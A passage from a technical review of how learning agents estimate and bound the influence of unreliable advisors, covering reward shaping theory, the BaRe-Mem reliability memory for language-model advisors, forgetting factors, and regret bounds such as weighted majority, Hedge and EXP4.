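An agent can also judge a piece of advice by whether following it more closely leads to more own reward. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, start with a composite reward in which the weight depends on the state and action:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + z(s, a) f(s, a)

Here f is the advisor's shaping reward and z is its weight. A neural network computes z, so similar states get similar weights without a separate record for each. The weights can be negative and don't have to sum to 1.

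Training alternates between an inner loop, which improves the policy on the composite reward, and an outer loop, which adjusts z. The outer loop runs the new policy on the original task, measures only its own reward, and changes z to increase that reward. This addresses the complaint that Bayesian model combination rewards good predictions instead of useful advice.

The outer loop must calculate how a change in z would have changed the policy. One version traces the effect through the latest policy update. It raises the weight in a state if a higher weight there would have pushed the policy towards an action that earned more own reward. A second version also traces the effect through earlier updates, which takes far more computation. The third gives the policy the weights as an extra input, which makes their effect easy to calculate.

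Hu and colleagues tested three versions of the method on a pole-balancing task with episodes of up to 200 steps. The task's own reward was −1 when the pole fell and 0 otherwise. With a helpful shaping reward of 0.1 for pushing the right way, two of the versions raised their average weight from 1 to 1.5 and 1.8. With a harmful shaping reward that subtracted 0.1 whenever the pole's angle shrank, all three learned negative weights. When the task used continuous actions, the two tracing versions reached about 180 steps, close to a learner without shaping, and the third reached 130. An agent that simply added the harmful reward to the task's own reward performed poorly throughout.

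In both of these tests the advice was equally good or bad in every state, and a single learned weight worked better and faster than any of the three versions. In another test, the shaping reward was helpful when the pole leaned right and harmful when it leaned left, and the state-dependent weights did best. Flexible weights are therefore a handicap unless reliability varies between states.

Random shaping rewards were harder to handle. With discrete actions, all three versions reached about 150 steps, while a learner without shaping reached 170. The method also needs a lot of experience (1.2 million steps per run on this small task). Because f need not come from a potential function, the best policy may change while the weights are being learned.

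### BaRe-Mem: reliability by source and question

Language models that consult other language models have the same problem, except that reliability varies with the question instead of the state. A model that is good at mathematics may be poor at science questions. *Σ-Mem* (2026) described the solution as a "reliability memory" that records which models to trust and when. Its successor is *BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026).

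In BaRe-Mem, a central model reads the question and every advisor's answer, and its internal activations supply a vector for each. The score for advisor k's answer is

wₖ · (question vector) + w_c · (answer vector) + w₀

The first term is how reliable advisor k tends to be on questions like this one. The second is evidence from the answer itself, with weights that all advisors share. After somebody verifies an answer, the system uses Bayesian linear regression to fit the score to +1 if the answer was correct and −1 if it wasn't. One verified answer therefore changes the estimates for all similar questions. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026) points out that, by contrast, agents that store advice state by state without generalizing are poorly suited to large or continuous tasks.

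The regression gives a predicted score μ and its uncertainty v, and the estimated reliability is

p = Φ(μ / √(1 + v))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With no evidence, p is 0.5. In the simplest case, with a single constant input and a prior variance of 1, two correct answers raise p to 0.66 and then 0.72, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.59. Later answers move it less as v shrinks.

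The formula doesn't give extreme estimates, even with unlimited evidence. In this simple case, the estimated reliability ends at 0.16 for an advisor who is always wrong and 0.84 for one who is always right. Feng and colleagues saw the same thing in their experiments, where advisors with an accuracy near 0 kept an estimated reliability of about 0.2.

The system uses p in two ways. It reduces the central model's attention to each advisor in proportion to how far that advisor falls below the best one. These are relative weights, so they can't show that the whole pool is bad. BaRe-Mem therefore also estimates κ, the central model's chance of being right on its own, which lets its own answer play the part of a null advisor. If T is the reliability of the best advisor, the estimated accuracy after consulting is

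A(T) = Tρ + (1 − T)(κ − δ)

where ρ is the model's accuracy with good advice and δ is how much bad advice hurts it. The system learns both from verified questions and consults only if A(T) is at least κ. With ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.2 and κ = 0.6, it consults when T is at least 0.4. If the model's own accuracy is 0.8, T has to reach 0.67.

The tests used six advisors and replaced a growing share of their answers with fluent but incorrect ones. The table shows accuracy in percent for one central model, Qwen3-14B, on the harder set of tasks.

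| Method | 0% misleading | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central model alone | 66.5 | 66.5 | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| Majority vote of advisors | 64.1 | 24.5 | 5.9 | 1.2 |
| All advice, no memory | 69.8 | 60.4 | 55.2 | 50.6 |
| Weighted advice, always consults | 75.6 | 69.5 | 65.2 | 54.7 |
| BaRe-Mem | 76.1 | 71.6 | 69.9 | 68.6 |
| *Questions on which BaRe-Mem consults* | *90* | *76* | *61* | *21* |

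Most of the gain comes from weighting the advisors when the advice is good, and from the option not to consult them when it is bad. On these tasks, all six central models stayed above their solo accuracy at every level of misleading advice. The one exception on the easier tasks was Qwen2.5-7B, which still consulted on 77% of questions when 100% of the advice was misleading and scored 69.3%, compared with 70.6% alone.

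Verifying less than 1% of the answers, about 170 questions, gave a clear improvement even when the system split reliability by question.

A second experiment compares this approach with keeping one number per advisor. A lead model assigned 6,404 small research questions to different workers, using either BaRe-Mem or a count of each worker's past successes. When the answer key was used to decide whether to try another worker, BaRe-Mem completed 52–55% of the full tasks, 1.8 to 4.9 percentage points more than the success counts. The advantage held for all six lead models but was much smaller than in the grid with advisors A and B, perhaps because real advisors differ less neatly by question.

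All of this depends on verified answers. Even in the condition where nobody checked a worker's report before accepting it, the system later received the correct answer for its memory.

### When reliability changes over time

Feng and colleagues prove that BaRe-Mem's estimates don't depend on the order of the verified answers, so an answer from last year counts as much as one from today. They didn't test an advisor whose reliability changed partway through.

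The usual remedy is a *forgetting factor* λ, slightly below 1. Before adding each new observation, the agent multiplies the weights of all the old ones by λ. The weights then add up to about 1/(1 − λ), which *QueryMarket* (2026) calls the effective memory size. The estimator of C applies a factor of 0.98 to its running average, which gives an effective memory of about 50 observations. *ParetoBandit* (2026), which chooses among language models to answer requests, gives an example with a factor of 0.997, for an effective memory of about 333 observations.

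A shorter memory reacts faster but gives noisier estimates. In the table, an advisor has a long record with C = 0.8 and then suddenly drops to C = 0.2. The last column shows how many further checked labels it takes for the estimate to fall to 0.5 on average.

| Forgetting factor | Memory | Typical error before the change | Labels to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.092 | 7 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 0.040 | 35 |
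| 0.997 | 333 | 0.015 | 231 |
| 1 (after 1,000 labels) | all | 0.013 | 1,000 |

With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the estimated reliability of a steady advisor would often stray from 0.8 to 0.7 or 0.9, which changes the log-odds weight from 1.39 to 0.85 or 2.20. With no forgetting, the agent would keep trusting an inverted advisor for another 1,000 labels. Which error is worse depends on how often advisors change, and the agent usually doesn't know this rate.

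In a related setting, *NCCL-BOT* (2026), a system for tuning network communication, recovered most of the loss from a sudden change by forgetting older observations, and lost almost nothing when conditions were stable. The tests lasted only 100 rounds, so they don't show how much a short memory hurts performance over a long run. The paper also considers detecting the change and starting over, but the detector it examines would need several hundred to over a thousand samples per option, and few advisors give that many checked labels.

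A *sliding window* is a simpler alternative that uses only the last W observations. *Ballad* (2026) describes a version for choosing among language models whose usefulness drifts during a search. The system automatically retries any model it hasn't tried within the window. An agent that weights advisors needs a similar rule, or it may never notice that an advisor it stopped consulting has improved.

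The effect of a forgetting factor also depends on how often it is applied. Gimelfarb and colleagues' agent updates its weights after every recorded return, and an episode can have 200 of them. Applying a factor of 0.98 at each return would give the agent a memory of about 50 returns, or a quarter of such an episode. Applying it once per episode would extend that memory to about 50 episodes.

Forgetting old labels and splitting them by cell both leave less data for each estimate. If the agent in the 6×6 grid remembers the last 50 labels overall, it has fewer than two per cell on average. If it remembers 50 labels for each cell instead, it has to collect about 1,800 new ones to refresh the whole grid, and by then the advisor may have changed again. Grouping cells, or using a model that generalizes between them as BaRe-Mem does, reduces this problem.

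An agent that knows what kinds of advisor to expect can do better than one that forgets old evidence at a fixed rate. In *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025), the agent holds beliefs about both the advisor's type and the state of the world, and updates them together with Bayes' rule. It can also ask for a suggestion, which carries a penalty, when it expects the benefit to exceed the penalty.

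Knowing which types of advisor are possible helps an agent detect a change sooner. Suppose an advisor is always either good (C = 0.8) or inverted (C = 0.2), and has a 2% chance of switching before each label. After a long run of correct labels, the agent is 99% sure that the advisor is good. Three wrong labels in a row lower this to 32%, whereas an agent using a forgetting factor of 0.98 would need about 35 to start distrusting the advisor. The agent will sometimes mistake bad luck for a switch, since the chance that three given labels from a good advisor are all wrong is 1 in 125. It also assumes that switches are random, which a strategic advisor's would not be.

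## What reward shaping theory guarantees when the advice is wrong

None of the methods for estimating reliability guarantees that the agent will trust the right advisor. But Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that if the advice is added to the reward as potential-based shaping, the best policy doesn't depend on which advisor the agent trusts.

### Why a wrong potential leaves the best policy unchanged

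Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and receives F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at each step. Its discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The same happens to every state in between, so after T steps the sum "telescopes" to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first term is zero if the episode ends in a state with a score of 0. In a task that never ends, it shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the scores are bounded. Either way, the return from s₀ changes by −Φ(s₀) under every policy, so the policies keep their order and one that was almost the best is still just as close.

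The proof does not depend on how good Φ is. The table shows the column of cells from the first section, now with the inverted advisor, Φ = −V\*. The returns are for an agent that acts optimally after its first move.

| Cell | Immediate reward, up | Immediate reward, down | Return, up | Return, down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 0.171 | 0 | 1.629 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 2.00 | 1.81 | 2.00 |

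In cells 1 and 2, the wrong move gives a larger immediate reward. The right move still has the higher return, by the same margin as without advice, because the advisor raises both returns in each row by the same amount.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best. As Bahrpeyma points out, this means that no other form is safe in all tasks, not that every other added reward does harm.

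### Terminal states and changing weights

The score an advisor gives the final state can change which policy is best. Suppose an advisor to the column scores the goal at −2 and every other cell at 0. Stepping from cell 3 into the goal then gives a reward of 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, while moving between the other cells forever gives 0, so the best policy for the composite reward never reaches the goal. The standard remedy, which Bahrpeyma credits to Grzes's *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2017), is to set Φ = 0 in every state that ends an episode.

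This condition is easy to overlook when an advisor's scores come from a formula. The grid-world heuristic that Gimelfarb and colleagues used gives 2.2 once the agent has collected all five flags, and their pseudocode has no step that sets this to 0. The omission probably did little harm, since with γ = 1 it adds the same 2.2 to every completed attempt. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) extends the condition to episodes that stop at a step limit, where the last state also needs a score of 0.

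If every advisor scores the terminal states at 0, any weighted average of their scores is also 0 there. An agent that updates its weights only between episodes uses one fixed potential in each episode, so the proof applies to each episode separately. The best policy stays the same even if the weight shifts to the worst advisor from one episode to the next.

Updating the weights during an episode takes more care. Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to this case in *Dynamic potential-based reward shaping* (2012), with the shaping reward

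F = γΦ_new(s′) − Φ_old(s)

Here Φ_old(s) is the score that s had when the agent arrived, so subtracting it cancels what the agent received for arriving. Suppose the agent enters a state with a score of 2, and a change in an advisor's weight raises the score to 5 before the agent leaves. If the agent computes all of F with the new weights, it receives 2 on entering and loses 5 on leaving, so the route looks 3 points worse only because the weight changed.

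Deep Q-learning complicates this because it stores past steps and learns from them again later. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways to recompute the stored shaping rewards. Updating only the arrival score breaks the cancellation. Updating both scores with the current weights gives a valid potential-based reward at that moment, but the learning target then shifts slightly each time the weights change, and the theorem doesn't cover how well the agent learns under those shifts.

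The theorem doesn't show that the weights converge. It also doesn't limit how much reward the agent loses while learning, which would require a regret bound.

### Shaping as a first guess at the values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, made the harm a bad potential does much clearer by comparing two Q-learners. The first starts with all its Q-values at 0 and receives shaping rewards. The second receives no shaping rewards but starts with Q(s, a) = Φ(s). If both have the same experiences, the second learner's Q-value for each state-action pair always equals the first's plus Φ(s).

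The proof is by induction. Suppose the tables differ by exactly Φ before an update. The first learner moves its estimate in proportion to the error

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

The second learner's error is r + γ max[Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)], which is the same expression rearranged. Both tables therefore change by the same amount and still differ by Φ.

Adding Φ(s) to every action in a state doesn't change which action looks best or by how much. The two learners therefore behave identically under the usual ways of choosing actions, including always taking the best one with occasional random moves. Wiewiora concludes that in a task with a table of states, a programmer can skip the shaping and put the advice straight into the starting values. (Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming the same equivalence for neural networks.)

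A fixed potential thus acts as an initial guess that the agent gradually corrects through experience, but a bad guess can delay that experience. Suppose an agent starts each episode in cell 1 and makes a random move 10% of the time. Without advice, all its Q-values stay at 0 until it first finds the goal, so it moves at random and reaches the goal in one attempt out of four.

The inverted advisor is equivalent to starting values of −0.81, −0.90 and −1.00. One step into the dead end raises the value of "up" in cell 1 towards 0, above the value of "down". One step up from cell 2 has the same effect there. From then on, the agent moves down in these two cells only 5% of the time. If it hasn't yet reached cell 3, its chance of finding the goal in the next episode is about 1 in 750.

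With the perfect advisor, the starting values are 0.81, 0.90 and 1.00. Making a wrong move now lowers that move's value, so the agent makes each mistake about once.

Wiewiora warns more generally that, in tasks where the agent has to find a goal, starting values that are too low can make the search time grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If the task is deterministic and the starting values are too high, the time grows only polynomially, because whatever the agent tries turns out worse than its estimate and it moves on to something else.

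*On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (Dai, 2022) reaches a much milder conclusion. It measures how much reward an agent must forgo, in the worst case, to get from one state to another, which affects a bound on learning speed. It proves that potential-based shaping can change this quantity by at most a factor of two. The two results probably differ because the learners explore differently. Dai analyzes optimistic agents, which assume the best about whatever they don't know, so a bad potential can't easily keep them away from part of the task, as it can with an agent that relies on occasional random moves.

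### How changing weights disturb learned values

When the agent updates its weights between episodes, Φ̂ changes but the shaped table does not. By the same equivalence, this amounts to adding Φ̂_new(s) − Φ̂_old(s) to every Q-value in state s of the equivalent learner without shaping. Each weight update therefore overwrites some of what the agent has learned with new advice.

Suppose the agent can go left for a return of 5 or right for a return of 10, and either choice ends the episode. It tries right while the combined score of the starting state is 8, and learns a value of 10 − 8 = 2. The weights then change and the score drops to 0. The agent tries left and learns a value of 5. Both values were correct when the agent learned them, but it now prefers left and will try right again only if it makes a random move.

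The mistake disappears with enough further visits if the weights settle and the agent keeps exploring. In the grid world of Gimelfarb and colleagues, the chance of a random move in episode t was 0.98ᵗ, or about 2% by episode 200 and 0.03% by episode 400. A large change in the weights that late could leave errors that the agent has little chance to correct.

An agent could prevent this by adding Φ̂_old(s) − Φ̂_new(s) to every entry in its table whenever the weights change. But by Wiewiora's argument, it would then learn exactly as if it had kept its first set of weights. New weights can influence this kind of learner only by changing the values, so the agent can't benefit from them without some disturbance.

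### What a constant shift can do

Müller and Kudenko measured how much learning depends on the match between a potential and the starting Q-values. They first used V\* itself as the potential in a 25×25 grid, so every right move had a reward of 0 and every wrong move had a lower one. Learners whose Q-values started at −1 or 1 still failed to converge within 100,000 steps. Those that started at 0 converged fast but took much longer to become stable, and a starting value of 0.01 removed that delay.

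The first update explains this. When all the Q-values are still at Q₀, the value of a move rises only if its composite reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀. With Q₀ = −1 and γ = 0.95, the threshold is −0.05. A wrong move far from the goal has a composite reward above that, so its value rises and the agent repeats it. With Q₀ = 1, even the right moves lose value, so the agent has to try every move many times.

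Their remedy is to add a constant to the potential in every non-terminal state:

Φ_b(s) = Φ(s) − b/(1 − γ)

This raises the reward for each ordinary step by b and leaves the advisor's ranking of the states unchanged. Choosing b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, where r is the task's own usual reward per step, removes the mismatch. But the potential of terminal states must stay at 0, so a step that ends the episode gains b/(1 − γ) instead of b.

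| Task | Own reward per step | Shift b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0, then 1 at the goal | matched | reached the best policy within 250,000 steps |
| Grid | 0, then 1 at the goal | not matched | no improvement |
| Grid | −1 | matched | some runs converged very quickly, others not at all |
| Cart Pole | 1 | 0 or below | learned faster and better than without shaping |
| Cart Pole | 1 | above 0 | performance close to zero |
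| Mountain Car | −1 | 0 or 1 | solved reliably, best with 1 |
| Mountain Car | −1 | other values | not solved reliably |

The failed grid runs in the third row show the effect of the final step. With r = −1, Q₀ = 0 and γ = 0.95, the matched shift is 1, and ending an episode gives an extra reward of 20. Episodes also ended after 250 steps, so some agents learned to return to the places where the time limit had stopped them. The Cart Pole failures probably have a similar cause. With γ = 0.99, a shift of 1 gives the agent an immediate reward of 100 for letting the pole fall.

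All these potentials leave the best policy unchanged, and within each task they rank the states in the same order. The results still range from reliable success to complete failure. The tasks are small, with 5 runs per setting in the grid and 10 in the other two, but the differences are large.

This problem can arise in a pool of advisors even if nobody shifts the scores deliberately. If one advisor scores states around 20 and another around 0, moving half the weight from one to the other changes the average score by 10. With γ = 0.95, that changes the reward for every ordinary step by 0.5. Putting all the advisors on the same scale beforehand would help.

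Shaping can penalize an improvement even when the advisor ranks every state correctly. With γ = 0.95, moving from a state with a score of 0.80 to one with 0.84 gives a shaping reward of 0.95 × 0.84 − 0.80 = −0.002. Müller and Kudenko reduce this problem by making the potential grow exponentially, so that each improvement is large compared with the previous score.

### A limit on the damage from arbitrary rewards

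If an advisor adds rewards that don't come from a potential, the best policy can change. The agent can still limit the damage by limiting their size. Suppose the advisors' weighted terms add up to between −ε and ε at every step. Any policy's return then changes by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

Let π\* be the best policy for the own reward and π′ the best one for the composite reward. Three steps show how much own reward the agent can lose by following π′:

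1. The own return of π′ is at least its composite return minus ε/(1 − γ).
2. The composite return of π′ is at least that of π\*, because π′ is the best policy for the composite reward.
3. The composite return of π\* is at least its own return minus ε/(1 − γ).

Together, these give a loss of at most

2ε/(1 − γ)

With ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.95, this bound is 2.0. If the agent's own reward lies between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 20, so the agent loses at most a tenth of that.

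No smaller bound would hold for every task. Suppose option A gives a reward of 0.1 per step forever and option B gives none. An advisor who subtracts 0.05 from A's reward and adds 0.05 to B's at each step makes the two options look equal. With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent that picks B loses 0.1/(1 − 0.95) = 2.0 in total discounted reward.

But when rewards are rare, the bound is often too loose to be useful. In cell 2 of the column, where γ = 0.9 and the best return is 0.9, it guarantees nothing once ε reaches 0.045. The advisor who gives a bonus for stepping from cell 2 to cell 3 leaves the best policy unchanged until the bonus exceeds about 0.21, when moving back and forth between the two cells starts to earn a higher return than finishing.

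A designer can enforce the bound without knowing anything about the advisors by clipping each advisor's term to between −1 and 1 and making the weights sum to at most β. Then ε = β. With γ = 0.95, β must be at most 0.0125 to keep the loss to 0.5 or less. A limit this small protects strongly against bad advice, but it also leaves good advisors with little influence.

Letting β decay solves this, because advice can be strong at first and fade later. The composite reward changes each optimal Q-value by at most ε/(1 − γ). Once 2ε/(1 − γ) is smaller than the gap between the best and second-best actions in every state, the best action is the same with and without advice. The smallest gap in the column is 0.171, so the bias disappears once ε falls below 0.0086 and doesn't return as β keeps falling to zero.

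This describes the best policy for the current reward, which the agent may not have learned yet. Its Q-values still contain some of the earlier advice. With a learning rate of 0.1, it takes 22 more visits to shrink an old error to a tenth of its size, and the agent has to keep trying the actions that the bad advice made it avoid. If the weight and the exploration both fade early, the agent can stay with a bad policy that its reward no longer supports.

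### Turning arbitrary rewards into potentials

In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015), Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues tried to avoid both the restriction to potentials and the loss. Their agent learns a second value function A(s, a), the long-run value of the advisor's rewards, and uses −A as a potential that changes as the agent learns. The shaping reward is then

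F = A(s, a) − γA(s′, a′)

A(s, a) is a value, so it equals the advisor's reward for this step plus γA(s′, a′). Once the agent has learned A, F therefore equals the advisor's reward (on average, if the task is random). This means an advisor can give any reward, and the agent receives it in potential-based form.

This result turned out to be wrong. *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran, 2022) restates an extra condition for potentials that score actions as well as states. The telescoping sum leaves −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back to its learned values before it chooses an action. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues mistakenly argued that only the starting potential mattered, so an agent whose potential started at zero everywhere would have nothing to add back.

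Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found the error in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. A Q-value at time t counts the rewards from t onward, so the sum begins at t and leaves the current potential. The starting potential is the right correction only for the first move. Without a correction for the current potential, the agent optimizes its own reward plus the advisor's, and the bonus of 0.5 in the column would again send it back and forth forever. The flaw isn't in dispute, since Harutyunyan is a co-author of the 2020 paper.

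The original experiments used only good advice, so they didn't reveal the problem. Behboudian and colleagues tested a 2×2 grid in which the advisor gave 1 point for moving away from the goal. Over 50 runs, the original method didn't converge to the best policy, even with more exploration. The method converged to the best policy when they added the current potential back.

But the corrected method learned more slowly than an agent without advice, even when the advisor was good. The first advised move shows why. Suppose the advisor gives 1 point for it, the agent's own reward is 0, and the learning rate for A is 0.1. A rises from 0 to 0.1. The shaping reward is 0 because it uses the value of A from before the update, so the Q-value doesn't change. The correction then subtracts 0.1, which makes the recommended action look worse than the others.

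*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives another way to convert such rewards, putting bonuses for exploring into potential-based form. In two small test environments, this kept the agent from settling on a worse policy and could speed up training. Bahrpeyma describes a generalization by the same group in which a penalty of equal discounted value cancels every bonus before the episode ends. With γ = 0.9, for example, a bonus of 0.5 leads to a penalty of 1.43 ten steps later. The agent can't gain by going in circles to collect bonuses, but the method works only if the episode ends. The group designed it for an agent's own curiosity, so it is less clear how well it works with outside advisors.

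### Keeping the advice out of the reward

Behboudian and colleagues proposed a simpler solution, *policy invariant explicit shaping* (PIES). The agent learns Q from its own reward alone and learns A separately. It then chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + ξA(s, a)

The coefficient ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/K after each episode, so the advice has no influence after K episodes. Until then, bad advice can lead the agent to the wrong states, but it never enters the Q-values as reward. Those Q-values are also a cleaner basis for judging advisors than ones learned from the composite reward.

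In the 2×2 grid, PIES found the best policy despite the bad advisor and learned slightly faster with the good one. It also beat an unadvised learner in a 20×20 grid and a pole-balancing task, but those two tests used only good advice. It is therefore unknown how much a bad advisor would delay PIES in a larger task.

The researchers also tuned K to the quality of the advice, using 5 episodes for the bad advisor and 50 for the good one in the small grid. An agent that doesn't know whether its advisor is good or bad can't do this, so PIES has the usual drawback of a fixed schedule, as *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* points out.

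An estimate of the advisor's reliability could do part of this job. The schedule would set only an upper limit on ξ, and the agent would lower ξ further whenever its estimate fell. The guarantee would hold however bad the estimate was, because the limit would still reach zero. LUNAA's rising probability of rejecting advice already works in much the same way. Because the estimate would also help protect the agent from bad advice, the limit could fall slowly enough for good advice to be useful.

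## Regret bounds against the best advisor

A *regret bound* limits how much the agent loses while it works out whom to trust, which policy invariance does not do. Regret is the agent's total loss minus the total loss of a comparator, usually the advisor who did best over the whole record. The bounds for repeated decisions need no model of the advisors and hold for every sequence of advice and outcomes, even one that an adversary picked.

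A regret bound limits only how much worse the agent does than the best advisor. If the best advisor in the pool is wrong 45% of the time, an agent with zero regret is also wrong 45% of the time.

### Weighted majority

*The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) studies yes-or-no questions. Every advisor starts with a weight of 1, and the agent gives the answer with more total weight behind it. Whenever that answer is wrong, the agent multiplies each wrong advisor's weight by β, a number between 0 and 1.

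The proof follows the total weight. When the agent makes a mistake, at least half of the weight was on the wrong answer, so the total falls to at most (1 + β)/2 of what it was. With N advisors, the total after M mistakes is at most N × ((1 + β)/2)^M. But an advisor who made m mistakes still has a weight of at least βᵐ, and the total can't be lower than that. Combining the two gives

M ≤ (ln N + m ln(1/β)) / ln(2/(1 + β))

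With five advisors and β = ½, the bound is about 2.4m + 5.6, so if the best advisor makes 100 mistakes, the agent makes at most 246.

Setting β to 0 discards each advisor after its first mistake. If one of the five never errs, the agent makes at most two mistakes, but if all of them err, the agent can end up with no advisors.

As β approaches 1, the factor on m falls towards 2, and no deterministic rule can get below 2. Suppose one advisor always says "right" and another always says "wrong". An adversary who knows the agent's rule can make the agent wrong in every round, while one of the two advisors is right in at least half of them. The agent can avoid this only by choosing at random.

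### Hedge

Freund and Schapire (1995), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, extended the idea to any losses between 0 and 1. Their algorithm, Hedge, gives each advisor the exponential weight exp(−ηL) and follows that advisor with probability equal to its share of the total weight. The agent's expected loss in a round is therefore the weighted average of the advisors' losses.

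The proof again follows the total weight W, which starts at N. Each round multiplies W by the weighted average of exp(−η × loss). Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality, says that this average is at most exp(−ηh + η²/8), where h is the agent's expected loss in that round. If H is the sum of these losses over T rounds and L_best is the best advisor's total loss, then

exp(−ηL_best) ≤ W ≤ N exp(−ηH + η²T/8)

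Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

H − L_best ≤ ln N/η + ηT/8

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N/T), where it equals √(T ln N/2). For five advisors and 10,000 rounds, η is 0.036 and the bound is 89.7. The agent therefore loses at most about 90 more than the best advisor, or 0.009 per round. With 500 advisors, the bound rises to only 176.

Freund and Schapire used a cruder inequality, which gives √(2L̃ ln N) + ln N, where L̃ is a limit on the best advisor's loss that the designer knows in advance. The bound is 181 if the designer knows only that this loss can't exceed 10,000, but below 20 if the designer knows it can't exceed 100.

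The bound holds even if the adversary sees the agent's weights before setting the losses. But regret is measured in units of the largest possible loss. If the worst kind of mistake is 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary one, an ordinary mistake has a loss of 0.001, and a regret of 90 equals 90,000 ordinary mistakes. A strategic advisor who saves its errors for the rounds where mistakes do the most damage can do a lot of harm within the bound.

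### When the agent sees only the result of its own action

Hedge requires every advisor's loss in every round. The agent can compute these losses when advisors score a state, because it can compare each score with the same return. But when advisors recommend different actions, the agent sees only the result of the action it took.

EXP4, which Auer and colleagues published in 2002, estimates the missing losses. Each advisor gives a probability for every action, and the agent averages these probabilities using its weights on the advisors, then draws an action from the averaged distribution. It divides the observed loss by the probability of the action it took and sets the estimated losses of the other actions to zero. If an action with probability 0.1 has a loss of 0.6, the estimate is 6 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, so it is correct on average. Each advisor's estimated loss is the average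 of these estimates, weighted by the probabilities that advisor gave, and the agent updates its weights as in Hedge.

With K actions, the expected regret is at most √(2KT ln N), according to *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). For four actions, five advisors and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 359, four times the figure for Hedge. The constant depends on the proof, and an older analysis in *A Survey on Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (2015) has 2.63 in place of √2, which raises the bound to 667.

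Both figures are averages over the agent's random choices, so a single run can do worse. *Explore no more* (2015) describes a variant, EXP4-IX, whose regret bound holds with any chosen probability. At 95% confidence, that bound is about 1,540 in the same example.

If there are more actions than advisors, the agent can treat each advisor as one option, follow the chosen advisor completely and attribute the result to that advisor alone. The regret bound then depends on the number of advisors, not the number of actions. With five advisors and 100 actions, it is 401, compared with 1,794 for the ordinary EXP4 bound.

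The known worst-case regret bounds can't be improved much. *Improved Regret Bounds for Bandits with Expert Advice* (2024) derives a lower bound of order √(KT ln(N/K)) when there are more advisors than actions. This matches an upper bound Kale proved in 2014, apart from constant factors and cases where N is close to K.

### Bayesian weights on arbitrary data

With η = 1 and a loss of −ln(p), exponential weights are the posterior weights of Bayesian model averaging. Before each return, the model-averaging prediction is the average of the advisors' densities under these weights. By Bayes' rule, the product of these predictions is the probability of the whole record under model averaging, and it equals the plain average of the N advisors' probabilities for that record.

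If model averaging starts with equal weights on N advisors, the probability it gives to the full sequence of outcomes is the average of the advisors' probabilities, which is at least 1/N of the largest. Its total log loss, the negative logarithm of this probability, is therefore at most ln N more than the best advisor's. For five advisors the difference is at most about 1.6, and Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016) note that this limit doesn't depend on the number of steps. The bound holds even if no advisor is right about everything.

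Model combination has a similar guarantee against the best fixed mixture of advisors. With a uniform prior, the exact posterior gives the whole record a probability equal to the average, over all weight vectors w in the simplex, of

(w·e₁)(w·e₂) … (w·e_T)

where eₜ lists the advisors' evidence for return t. Cover's 1991 investment method in *Universal Portfolios* has the same form. There, w says how to divide the money among stocks, eₜ lists the factors by which their prices change on day t, and the product is the investor's final wealth. Blum and Kalai give the bound for this method: its wealth is at least 1/(T + 1)^(N−1) of what the best fixed division would have earned. In terms of log loss, model combination is therefore within

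(N − 1) ln(T + 1)

of the best fixed mixture. The proof takes four steps:

1. Multiply out the product. Each term names one advisor for every return. If advisor i appears nᵢ times, the term is some evidence multiplied by w₁^n₁ × … × w_N^n_N.
2. There are T!/(n₁! … n_N!) orders with the same counts, all equally probable under w, and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. So even the best mixture makes the product of weights at most n₁! … n_N!/T!.
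3. The average of the same product over the uniform prior is (N − 1)! n₁! … n_N!/(T + N − 1)!.
4. Averaging therefore shrinks each term by at most a factor of (T + N − 1)!/(T!(N − 1)!), which is never more than (T + 1)^(N−1).

For five advisors and 10,000 returns, the bound is 36.8, or 33.7 with the exact factor from step 4.

The earlier example with advisors A and B shows the difference between the two guarantees. Out of 1,000 returns, 700 have evidence of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, and the other 300 have evidence of 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B.

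| Forecaster | Total log loss |
|---|---|
| B alone | 1,643 |
| A alone | 765 |
| Model averaging | 765 |
| Even split | 693 |
| Exact model combination | 614 |
| Best fixed mixture | 611 |

Averaging meets its guarantee by staying close to A. Combination has a looser bound, at 6.9 above its comparator versus 0.7 for averaging, but its comparator is 154 points better than averaging's.

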